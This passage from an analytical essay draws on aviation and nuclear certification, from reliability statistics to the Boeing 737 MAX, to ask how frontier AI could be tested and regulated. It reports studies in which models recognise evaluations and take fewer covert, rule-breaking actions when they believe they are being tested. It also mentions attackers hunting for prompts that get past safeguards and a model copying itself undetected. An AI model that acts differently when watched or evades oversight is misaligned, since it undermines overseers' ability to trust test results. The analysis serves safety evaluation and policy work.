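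Littlewood and Strigini show that a developer's past success with the same methods adds less confidence than one might expect. If a method has worked in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it works in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. An AI developer with ten harmless releases would face the same odds on its eleventh, even if that model closely resembled the others.

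Airliners nevertheless fly with a lot of software. The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, and it lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance" instead. Engineers write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete, and check the design against them. This work has to be more rigorous when an error could have worse consequences. The one-in-a-billion figure applies only to failures whose probability can be estimated statistically, such as a worn pump or a broken wire.

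Development assurance carries over to the ordinary software around an AI model, including its access controls and shutdown system, but it doesn't carry over well to the model itself, because there are no written requirements to check it against.

### Testing a model that anyone can use

Faster testing gives AI developers one advantage over aircraft makers. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could check even an extremely reliable system in about 16 months if the system received one input a day in real use and each test took a tenth of a second. A developer can run many copies of a model at once, so millions of tests are practical. Three million tests without a failure would put the failure rate below one in a million requests.

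Even a failure rate of one in a million requests may not be low enough. If people send the model a billion requests a day, it would fail 1,000 times a day. That would be excellent for wrong answers about recipes but terrible for instructions that help somebody build a weapon.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Tests of a flight computer can at least match the range of speeds, altitudes and faults that an aircraft will meet. A frontier model has no such range, and a million test conversations would reveal little about how it behaves once it is connected to email or a bank account. Different versions of the same question are also not independent tests, so a large test set may provide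 less evidence than its size suggests.

Attackers make the sampling problem worse because they search for inputs that make the model fail. Suppose one random prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. An ordinary user will probably never find such a prompt, but a program that tries a million random prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The attacker can then reuse the prompt and publish it. Real attackers also learn from attempts that nearly work, so they should do better than random guessing.

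For misuse, then, it would be more useful to know how much time, money and skill an attacker needs than how often the model fails on typical prompts. A developer can measure this by paying capable people to attack the model and recording how long they take. But this only measures the effort those people needed, using the methods they knew about.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, threatens the evidence in a different way. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured it by asking models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement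 would score 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human judges scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of an AI system using tools to carry out a task than on ordinary chats.

Recognising a test undermines the result only if the model then behaves differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues tested a method for training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this belief made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the test. Developers have since replaced o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with much more capable models,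 so results for the older models are a poor guide to how well today's models recognise tests.

A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly raise the upper limit that the 3/n rule gives for its failure rate. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, but recognises 90% of them as tests and would behave well in those however it behaves elsewhere. Only the other 300 tests are informative, so the limit rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If the model recognises 99%, the limit is one in 10. The examiner doesn't know what share the model recognised. It is useful evidence when a model writes that it suspects a test, but a model can also recognise a test without writing anything down.

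Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on records of actual use. They can also examine the model's internal workings for signs that it has noticed it is being tested. Neither method lets the examiner work out how many tests to discard. Adding thousands more tests of the same kind won't help, since the model will probably recognise those too.

### Calculating an accident nobody has seen

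Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often an accident will happen by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it. Core melts are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them, but pumps and generators fail often enough for engineers to keep statistics on them.

An event tree is the simplest way to see how this works. The analyst begins with something that could start an accident, such as a plant losing its connection to the electricity grid, and then asks whether each barrier works. The plant needs electricity to run the pumps that cool its fuel, which stays hot after the reactor shuts down. In this example, which has a realistic structure but invented figures, the plant loses grid power once in ten years, its emergency diesel generators fail one time in 100, and its steam-driven backup pump and the containment building around the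 reactor each fail one time in ten.

| What happens after grid power is lost | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Diesels work | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Diesels fail, steam pump works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Diesels and pump fail, containment holds | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.00009 |
| Diesels, pump and containment all fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.00001 |

The core melts in the last two cases, so the frequency of core damage is one in 10,000 a year, and that of a large release is one in 100,000 a year. A real assessment adds up the results of many such trees. Analysts get a number like the one in 100 for the diesels by drawing a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the combinations of broken parts and mistakes that could cause it.

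The example also shows defence in depth, which is the use of several barriers in series so that no single failure causes an accident. The NRC's advisers gave a good reason for it in 1980. They doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that a core melt was much rarer than one in 10,000 a year, because earthquakes, sabotage and other events could cause several failures at once. They therefore wanted a separate limit on the chance of a large release *after* the fuel had melted, and in 1987 they recommended that this chance be less than one in ten. Under that limit, a plant's owner could not excuse a weak containment building by claiming that it would never be needed.

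A developer could draw a similar tree for an AI model. It might start with a user asking for help with a cyberattack, then branch on whether the model refuses, whether a filter blocks the answer and whether staff notice the account. Some branches, such as the filter's, are easy to measure because filters process huge numbers of requests, but nobody has a record of how often a model copies itself to another computer when it has a real chance of going undetected.

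The tree might also be missing branches, because an analyst can only include accidents that somebody has imagined. Nuclear engineers can use reactor physics to help find them. The FAA leaves out some things it can describe, such as pilots' errors, because it does not consider it feasible to put numbers on them. Instead, it requires engineers to check that a crew would notice a fault and have time to respond. AI developers could similarly test whether the staff who monitor a model respond to staged alarms before counting those staff as a barrier.

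### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer only if the analyst allows for connections between failures. Take two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 times. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both:

shared failures: 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

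unrelated failures: (0.9 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 1/1,200,000

Once we include failures with a shared cause, which engineers call common-cause failures, the barriers fail together about once in 10,000 times. That is roughly 100 times as often as the simple calculation suggests, because it treats the failures as unrelated. Making the unrelated failures rarer would hardly change the total.

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan is the best-known case. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The running reactors shut down and the emergency diesels started, as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the site. The owner had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres. The water flooded the basements that held most of the diesels, along with switchgear and batteries. Only one of the site's 13 emergency diesels kept supplying power, and it was cooled by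 air rather than seawater and stood on higher ground. It saved reactors 5 and 6, but the cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted.

The danger at Fukushima depended on how often a large enough wave reached the coast, not on the chance of the diesels failing independently. If each had a one in 100 chance of failing independently, the chance of losing 12 at once would be one in a trillion trillion. The owner and the regulator had both been warned about larger waves, so better arithmetic alone would not have prevented the accident. The surviving diesel is a good argument for diversity, because its different cooling system and location helped the plant more than another dozen generators in the same basements would have.

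Diversity is harder to achieve in software. Engineers have tried having separate teams write the same program, then running all the versions and taking the majority output. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail, even if the teams never spoke.

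Long testing can fail to reveal that two versions of a program fail together more often than chance would predict. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure, so they would be tempted to assume independence and report a joint failure rate about a thousand times lower than the true one.

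AI safeguards look especially prone to shared flaws. A developer might train its model to refuse dangerous requests and then use a second model to check the answers. If both models started from the same network or learned from the same data, a prompt that gets past one could easily get past the other. Suppose each misses one harmful request in 1,000, and attackers send 10 million a year. If the misses were independent, 10 of those requests would get past both models. If a tenth of each model's misses were shared, about 1,000 would. Attackers will concentrate on the shared weakness once they find it, so the number could be much higher.

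The FAA expects manufacturers to check in three ways that their barriers are independent, and AI developers could copy all three. First, manufacturers look at equipment that sits close together, such as wires running through the same part of the aircraft. The AI equivalent might be safeguards that run on the same server. Second, they look at outside events that could damage several systems, such as a fire or a burst tyre. For an AI developer, a stolen administrator's password could compromise both filters and monitoring. Third, they look for errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that affect supposedly separate parts. Two checking models trained on the same mislabelled examples would share such an error.

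Even without an exact probability of failure, an examiner can refuse to count two safeguards as independent until the developer has attacked them together and reported how often both failed. A bad result would quickly show that the safeguards are not independent, though a good result would not prove that they are.

### How well the nuclear predictions have done

The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the NRC published in 1975, was the first full attempt to calculate the risk from American power reactors. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method and wanted the NRC to use it more, but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, two months before the accident at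 Three Mile Island, the NRC said that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable.

The calculations can now be compared with a longer operating record, roughly 20,000 reactor-years for the world's power reactors. Leaving aside a few early and experimental reactors, three accidents have melted five reactor cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one melted core per 4,000.

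With so few accidents, chance makes a big difference. If every reactor had exactly met the American goal of one core melt in 10,000 years, the expected number of accidents would be two, with about a one in three chance of three or more. So the record is worse than the goal but doesn't show that the goal was missed. Under the 1975 estimate, the expected number would be one, and three would be surprising but not extraordinary.

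Much lower estimates are harder to reconcile with the record. Japanese operators now calculate core damage frequencies between about one in a million and one in 100,000 per reactor-year. If every reactor in the world had always had a frequency of one in 100,000, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about one in 900. So nobody should assume that a typical reactor of the past was that safe. The Japanese figures could still be right, because they describe plants that have been strengthened since Fukushima, and the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design.

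Probabilistic risk assessment has been more useful for comparing weaknesses than for predicting total risk. NRC staff and advisers who reviewed the first safety goals in 1985 found it very valuable for deciding which problems to fix first, and recommended using it alongside traditional safety reviews. An AI developer could also benefit from a rough event tree, even if nobody believed its final number. For instance, if one filter accounts for most of the estimated protection, the developer knows to check that filter for weaknesses.

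### Limits on risk and limits on capability

AI developers mostly avoid these calculations by setting limits on what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares this approach with the targets used in older industries. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards once a model has it. Some laws also use compute thresholds, based on the amount of computation used in training. These are easy to check but only loosely related to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use them only to pick out models for closer examination.

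A capability threshold is much easier to test than a risk threshold, but it leaves open why the line is where it is. An example with invented numbers shows how a regulator could connect them. Suppose it decides that a model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack. It estimates that ten groups a year attempt one, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success. A model that doubled every group's chance would add:

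10 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000

The capability threshold should then be the point at which a model doubles an attacker's chance of success. The regulator could test for this by giving volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty, with and without the model. But if 100 groups were trying rather than the assumed ten, the same model would add ten times the permitted risk, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake.

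Koessler and colleagues recommend, roughly, that developers use risk thresholds to help choose their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They think risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to decide the matter alone, and they worry that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They also think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the acceptable level of risk, because setting it requires weighing the harm against the benefits and the cost of safeguards.

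Researchers have begun to build the risk models this would require. SaferAI, a non-profit, published nine of them in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each divides a type of cyberattack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. The inputs include AI models' scores on two tests of hacking skill. Human experts, and language models standing in for them, judged what a given score would mean for each step, and a computer simulation combined their estimates into a range.

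The method is weakest in linking a test score to a real attack, which rests almost entirely on judgement. There is no equivalent of the maintenance records that nuclear engineers use to estimate how often a pump fails. Using language models as additional experts makes it easy to collect more estimates, but the models may all share the same mistaken assumptions, so their agreement should carry little weight. The method does make each assumption visible, and an outsider who thinks one is wrong can change it and see how much the result changes.

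Better records would improve risk models more than further expert opinion would. Police and security companies could report how often criminals use AI in attacks and at which step it helps. Developers could report how many harmful requests get past each safeguard, and how many get past all of them. Until regulators have several years of such data, they could sensibly follow the NRC's use of its safety goals and use a risk threshold to judge whether the rules for AI are strict enough in general, without letting a calculated figure decide whether a particular AI model passes.

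## How reactors and aircraft are approved, and how approval has failed

Aviation and nuclear regulators treat a risk calculation as one part of a much longer examination. They agree with the applicant on what it must show, watch it do the work, and can intervene for as long as the machine operates. These procedures have helped make both industries very safe. But they also allowed an airliner into service with a fault that led to 346 deaths, and critics say they make new reactors slow and expensive to build.

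### Certifying an aircraft

A type certificate is an aviation authority's approval of an aircraft design. In the United States, the manufacturer first briefs the FAA on the aircraft and applies for a certificate, according to FAA's *How it Works* (2026), which divides the process into seven phases. The FAA then sets the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. Most come from the regulations in force on the day the manufacturer applies. An application for an airliner is normally valid for five years, according to eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the US government's online text of the rules, so a company that takes longer may have to meet newer requirements.

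When existing rules don't cover a new kind of equipment, the FAA writes special conditions, which must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. It wrote them in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the 787 fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours with passengers, batteries overheated on two aircraft within nine days. Nobody died, but the fleet stayed on the ground for three months while Boeing redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box. A frontier model would need special conditions for nearly everything, and the people writing them would have even less experience to draw on.

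The manufacturer next proposes how it will show that the design meets each requirement. It might bend a wing until it breaks, calculate what happens when an engine fails, or have inspectors examine the wiring. The FAA must agree to these methods before the work starts, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to pick the test that makes its design look best after seeing the results.

Once the manufacturer has shown that a part complies, it may not alter the part before the FAA tests it, unless the FAA agrees. The manufacturer must also sign a statement that the aircraft meets every requirement, and the FAA then decides for itself whether it does. If the design passes, the manufacturer is legally entitled to the certificate, but the FAA can still refuse if any feature would make the aircraft unsafe, even a feature that no rule mentions. An AI regulator would need this power even more, since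 nobody could write a complete list of requirements for a frontier model today.

The type certificate covers only the design, so the manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which it gets by showing that its factory can build every aircraft to that design. This stage would be easier for AI because copies of a model are identical, but somebody would still have to check that the filters, tools and permissions in each product match the ones the examiner saw.

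After an aircraft enters service, its manufacturer must report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they happened. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share, it issues an airworthiness directive, which eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* defines as a legally enforceable rule. An internal board first decides whether the problem needs a directive, and the FAA usually publishes a proposal before the final version, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. The FAA can skip the proposal in an emergency.

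A twin-engined airliner's permission to fly long ocean routes depends on how the aircraft performs in service, because if one engine fails, it must reach an airport on the other. For aircraft approved to fly up to two hours from an airport, the FAA requires the manufacturer to work with airlines to keep engine shutdowns across the world fleet to at most one per 20,000 engine hours. The limit is generally one per 50,000 hours for routes up to three hours from an airport and one per 100,000 beyond that. An AI regulator could widen a model's permissions in a similar way, but it would have to base the decision on failures that are frequent enough to measure and minor enough to tolerate.

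### Permission to test

A manufacturer can't finish showing that an aircraft is safe without flying it, so the FAA issues experimental certificates for test flights. The purposes of these certificates include research and showing that a design meets the rules, according to eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*. A certificate for either purpose lasts at most three years before renewal, and the holder may not use the aircraft for anything else.

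The FAA also limits who could get hurt by an experimental aircraft. The FAA's *Aircraft having experimental certificates* requires the pilot to stay inside an assigned area until tests have shown that the aircraft is controllable. The aviation lawyer Reigel says the pilot must also keep away from densely populated areas unless the FAA allows otherwise. Before the official flight tests for a type certificate, the manufacturer must complete the necessary ground tests and show that the aircraft's structure meets the rules.

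Stix and colleagues include experimental aircraft among the precedents for governing AI systems that developers use internally. A comparable permit for AI could name the staff who may use a model, the tools the model may use and the date the permit expires. Setting a boundary would be hard, because a model with an internet connection could reach computers anywhere in the world, whereas a test aircraft can be flown over a desert, far from any city. The permit would therefore have to depend on the developer's computer security, which the regulator would need to test before the model ran.

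### Licensing a reactor

American reactor licensing traditionally has two steps. A company first submits a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the site, the design and how the plant would withstand a list of possible accidents. If the NRC accepts the report, it issues a construction permit. To get an operating licence, the company then submits a final report on the plant as built.

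Licensing construction and operation separately lets a company start building before it has settled every detail, but it may spend billions of dollars before it learns whether it can run the plant. In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence that covers both. The company must complete the design review first, then pass a set of agreed inspections and tests before it loads fuel. For any expensive technology, refusing a finished product wastes everything the company has spent on it, so an early checkpoint takes some of the pressure to approve off the regulator.

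The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, also examines applications. In 1956 it told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, that there was not enough information to be confident that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The AEC allowed construction anyway and at first kept the committee's report from the public. Congress responded the next year by making the committee permanent, ordering it to publish its reports and requiring public hearings. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though no member of the public was hurt.

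People who live near a proposed plant can challenge the application at a hearing before a panel of judges. They have to show how the plant would affect them and raise a specific objection. This gives people who distrust both the company and the regulator a way to test the evidence, but it takes time, and most neighbours can't afford to hire their own nuclear engineers.

The operating licence includes technical specifications, which set limits on how the operator may run the plant. For example, a plant might have 72 hours to repair a broken emergency diesel generator before it must start shutting down. NRC inspectors based at the plant check that the operator follows these limits. An AI approval could include similar conditions. If the system that monitors a model's actions broke down, the developer might have an hour to restore it or suspend the model.

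The operator of a plant may make small changes without asking the NRC. The operator needs approval first if, among other things, a change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident covered by the safety analysis or make a new type of accident possible. Engineers can usually apply this test because they know which accidents the analysis covers and how the plant's parts affect each other.

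### Rules and goals

Britain leaves more for the operator to work out. The Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to a site licence, many of which require the operator to make "adequate arrangements" for something without specifying the arrangements. British law also requires the operator to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, which in practice means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A measure that costs £2 million and prevents an expected £1 million of harm may therefore be compulsory.

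The operator then has to argue that it has done enough, and the regulator's specialists try to find weaknesses in the argument. At agreed points, such as before the operator first loads fuel, work stops until the regulator allows it to continue. The British and American systems partly overlap, since American operators also write long safety analyses and British inspectors work from detailed published principles.

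Setting goals looks like a better fit for frontier AI, because a detailed rule about one generation of models could be out of date by the next. It also makes it harder for a company to defend a dangerous product by saying it followed every rule. But a regulator that judges arguments needs staff who understand the product nearly as well as its makers, and different examiners may reach different conclusions. It also isn't necessarily cheaper. A task force set up by the British government argued in 2025 that overcomplicated and risk-averse regulation had helped make Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power.

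### Company employees who act for the regulator

No aviation authority has enough engineers to check every drawing and calculation for a new airliner, so the FAA delegates to some of the manufacturer's own employees the job of deciding whether parts of the design meet the rules. These employees act on the FAA's behalf, but the company still pays their salaries. Boeing has had a company-wide authorisation since 2009, which gave it a large role in choosing and managing them.

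Delegation relies on engineers who work on a system every day and understand it better than a visiting official, and it lets the FAA spend its time on the newest and most dangerous features. AI regulators would also be tempted to delegate, since most people with the necessary skills work for developers. But employees may hesitate to make a finding that delays their own company's product, and a regulator that delegates routine work for long enough may lose the ability to recognise exceptions.

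### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The FAA had certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative, so Boeing applied to amend the existing type certificate, which let it keep older standards for many parts. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the pilots needed that training.

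The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS responded to the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

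At first MCAS acted only in extreme manoeuvres at high speed. It needed two kinds of signal to start, and it could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees. When test flights revealed handling problems at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover them. The new version needed only the angle-of-attack reading, and it could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. It could also start again after the pilots had corrected it, so one bad sensor could cause it to push the nose down repeatedly.

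The FAA bans single failures that cause a catastrophe, but the ban did not stop MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, because Boeing rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds, and federal guidance assumed four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result and that no rule required it to.

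Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed. But in 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that calling it a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS inside the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s already had. A Boeing engineer who was authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying it worked only far outside normal flight. At about the same time, Boeing was extending MCAS to ordinary low-speed flight.

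An international team of aviation authorities later found that Boeing had given information about MCAS in fragments to separate groups at the FAA, so nobody there could easily see what it all meant. The team thought that if the FAA's engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control pilots use to raise the nose. Boeing's lawyers replied that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to regulators by name and called it new. Both accounts can be true, because the FAA could have known that MCAS existed without knowing what it could do.

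Delegation made the gap harder to notice. The FAA at first kept control of most of the plans for certifying the MAX, but by late 2016 it had delegated about 87% of them to Boeing. That same year, a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor readings and MCAS activating repeatedly. The House committee found that these concerns didn't reach the FAA or lead to adequate changes. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

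On 28 October 2018 MCAS nearly brought down a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. A mechanic had just fitted a refurbished sensor, and its false readings made MCAS push the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain's report didn't mention that they had cut the power. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

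On 7 November the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond to this kind of movement but didn't mention MCAS. In a risk analysis finished by 3 December, it estimated that a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents in about 45 years if nobody corrected the fault, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, that would be one crash in about 42 million flight hours, a rate more than 20 times the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

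Even this estimate was probably much too low. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the FAA had concluded that 99 crews in 100 could follow the directive and react within ten seconds. At the predicted rate, the roughly 350 MAXs then in service had about a 1% chance of another such crash in the next three months. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and all 157 people on board died.

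China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. Aerospace America reported that the FAA's head later defended letting the plane keep flying after the first crash, saying the agency had thought the emergency directive was enough. The FAA had no fixed level of predicted risk at which it had to ground an aircraft. An AI regulator could remove some of this discretion by deciding, before it approves a model, what evidence would oblige the developer to withdraw it.

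In its report, the House committee's Democratic staff blamed the 737 MAX crashes on commercial pressure, bad assumptions about pilots, concealment by Boeing, conflicts of interest in delegation and Boeing's influence over FAA managers. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Investigators in Indonesia also found mistakes by Lion Air's crew and mechanics. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules, which would mean the rules allowed an aircraft that one faulty sensor could bring down. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked, although a jury acquitted the only one who went on trial.

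The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to activate only once each time the angle became too steep, and pilots now had to train in a simulator. The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind critical new features before it delegates findings on them. It must also approve the company engineers who act on its behalf, and it can fine a manufacturer that interferes with their work.

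Congress continued to let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years, so Boeing employees are still making findings for the FAA in 2026. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAXs, but in September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with the company and the FAA alternating weeks.

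### When the regulator also promotes the industry

From 1954 the AEC had the conflicting duties of encouraging companies to build nuclear power plants and deciding whether those plants were safe. Critics argued that it could not judge safety fairly while it was responsible for the industry's success, and the Detroit dispute was good evidence for this. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave responsibility for safety to the new NRC and for research and promotion to a separate agency. The FAA also had a duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress removed that duty after a fatal airliner crash in Florida.

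Japan had not made this separation before the Fukushima accident. Its nuclear safety agency belonged to the economics ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two. An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It described regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity, but the regulators did not make TEPCO prepare for one. Japan set up a new regulator outside the economics ministry later in 2012.

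Separating promotion from safety helps, but it doesn't prevent capture. By the time of the 737 MAX, the FAA no longer had a duty to promote aviation, but the House committee found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own safety experts at Boeing's request. In a draft 2020 survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much work to industry, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues don't report safety problems. A regulator with a sound legal structure can still be captured if it depends on industry for information or employs people who expect to work in the industry later.

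These problems would be hard to avoid with AI. Only a few companies build frontier models, they employ many of the leading experts, and governments want them to succeed for economic and military reasons. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of the department that also promotes the country's technology industry. This would matter much more if the institute could block a model's release instead of only giving advice.

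### What approval costs

Nuclear approval is slow and expensive. NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its first design for the NRC. The technical review then took about three and a half years. Applicants also pay for the NRC's time, at around $300 an hour in recent years, though developers of advanced reactors have paid a lower rate since October 2025.

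The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia show how hard it is to separate the cost of approval from other costs. The NRC took four years, from 2008 to 2012, to review the owners' application and grant a combined licence. Construction took more than ten years, and the reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice the expected cost of about $14 billion. Regulation probably caused some of the construction delay, since builders had to get approval for certain design changes, but inexperienced suppliers and a contractor's bankruptcy also slowed the work.

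American companies ordered no new reactors between 1978 and 2007, and people have argued for decades about why. American Action Forum, a think tank that supports the recent reforms, blames inefficient licensing and points out that only two reactors, both at Vogtle, have started operating under the process the NRC created in 1989. The NRC did raise costs after the accident at Three Mile Island, when it ordered changes to plants already under construction and builders had to tear out finished work.

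But electricity companies had begun cancelling reactors before that accident, because demand was growing more slowly than they expected and high interest rates made long projects expensive. Later, cheap natural gas made gas plants a more attractive investment. Slow reviews can't directly delay reactors that no company applies to build, but the expectation of a slow review may have discouraged companies from applying. Regulation is therefore very likely part of the explanation, but we can't reliably estimate its share from this history.

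President Trump took the critics' side in May 2025. The White House order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* required the agency to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and to enforce its deadlines by capping the fees it can charge. The order also cut the independent advisory committee to the minimum the law requires and directed it to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy", according to the official text on GovInfo. The NRC had until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules.

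The NRC has sped up some decisions. By May 2026 it had issued a construction permit for a new type of reactor by TerraPower, about two years after the company applied, and had renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in less than 12 months. American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reported that five of 27 planned rules were final by then and that the NRC had proposed another seven. By its own timetable, the NRC will miss the November deadline for changing its rules, although it said in March that it was on course. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that tracks the changes, listed the main licensing rule for 29 December in its July schedule. By September, according to the same group, the date for new radiation rules had slipped from 31 December to 17 February 2027.

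It is too early to know how the reforms have affected safety, because serious reactor accidents are so rare that even a large increase in risk might not show for decades. A deadline helps a company that is paying staff while it waits, but its effect on safety depends on what happens when time runs out. If the regulator can refuse an application that lacks evidence, the applicant has a reason to submit good evidence early. But the regulator's staff may approve something they don't understand if they expect trouble for every refusal.

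American drug regulation once had a similarly tight time limit. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. Even 60 days would be painful for an AI developer whose competitors release new models every few months. A law with a short deadline should therefore require refusal if the regulator runs out of time because the developer's evidence is incomplete. To be fair to developers, it should also give the regulator enough staff to meet the deadline when the evidence is good.

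### What an AI regulator would not have

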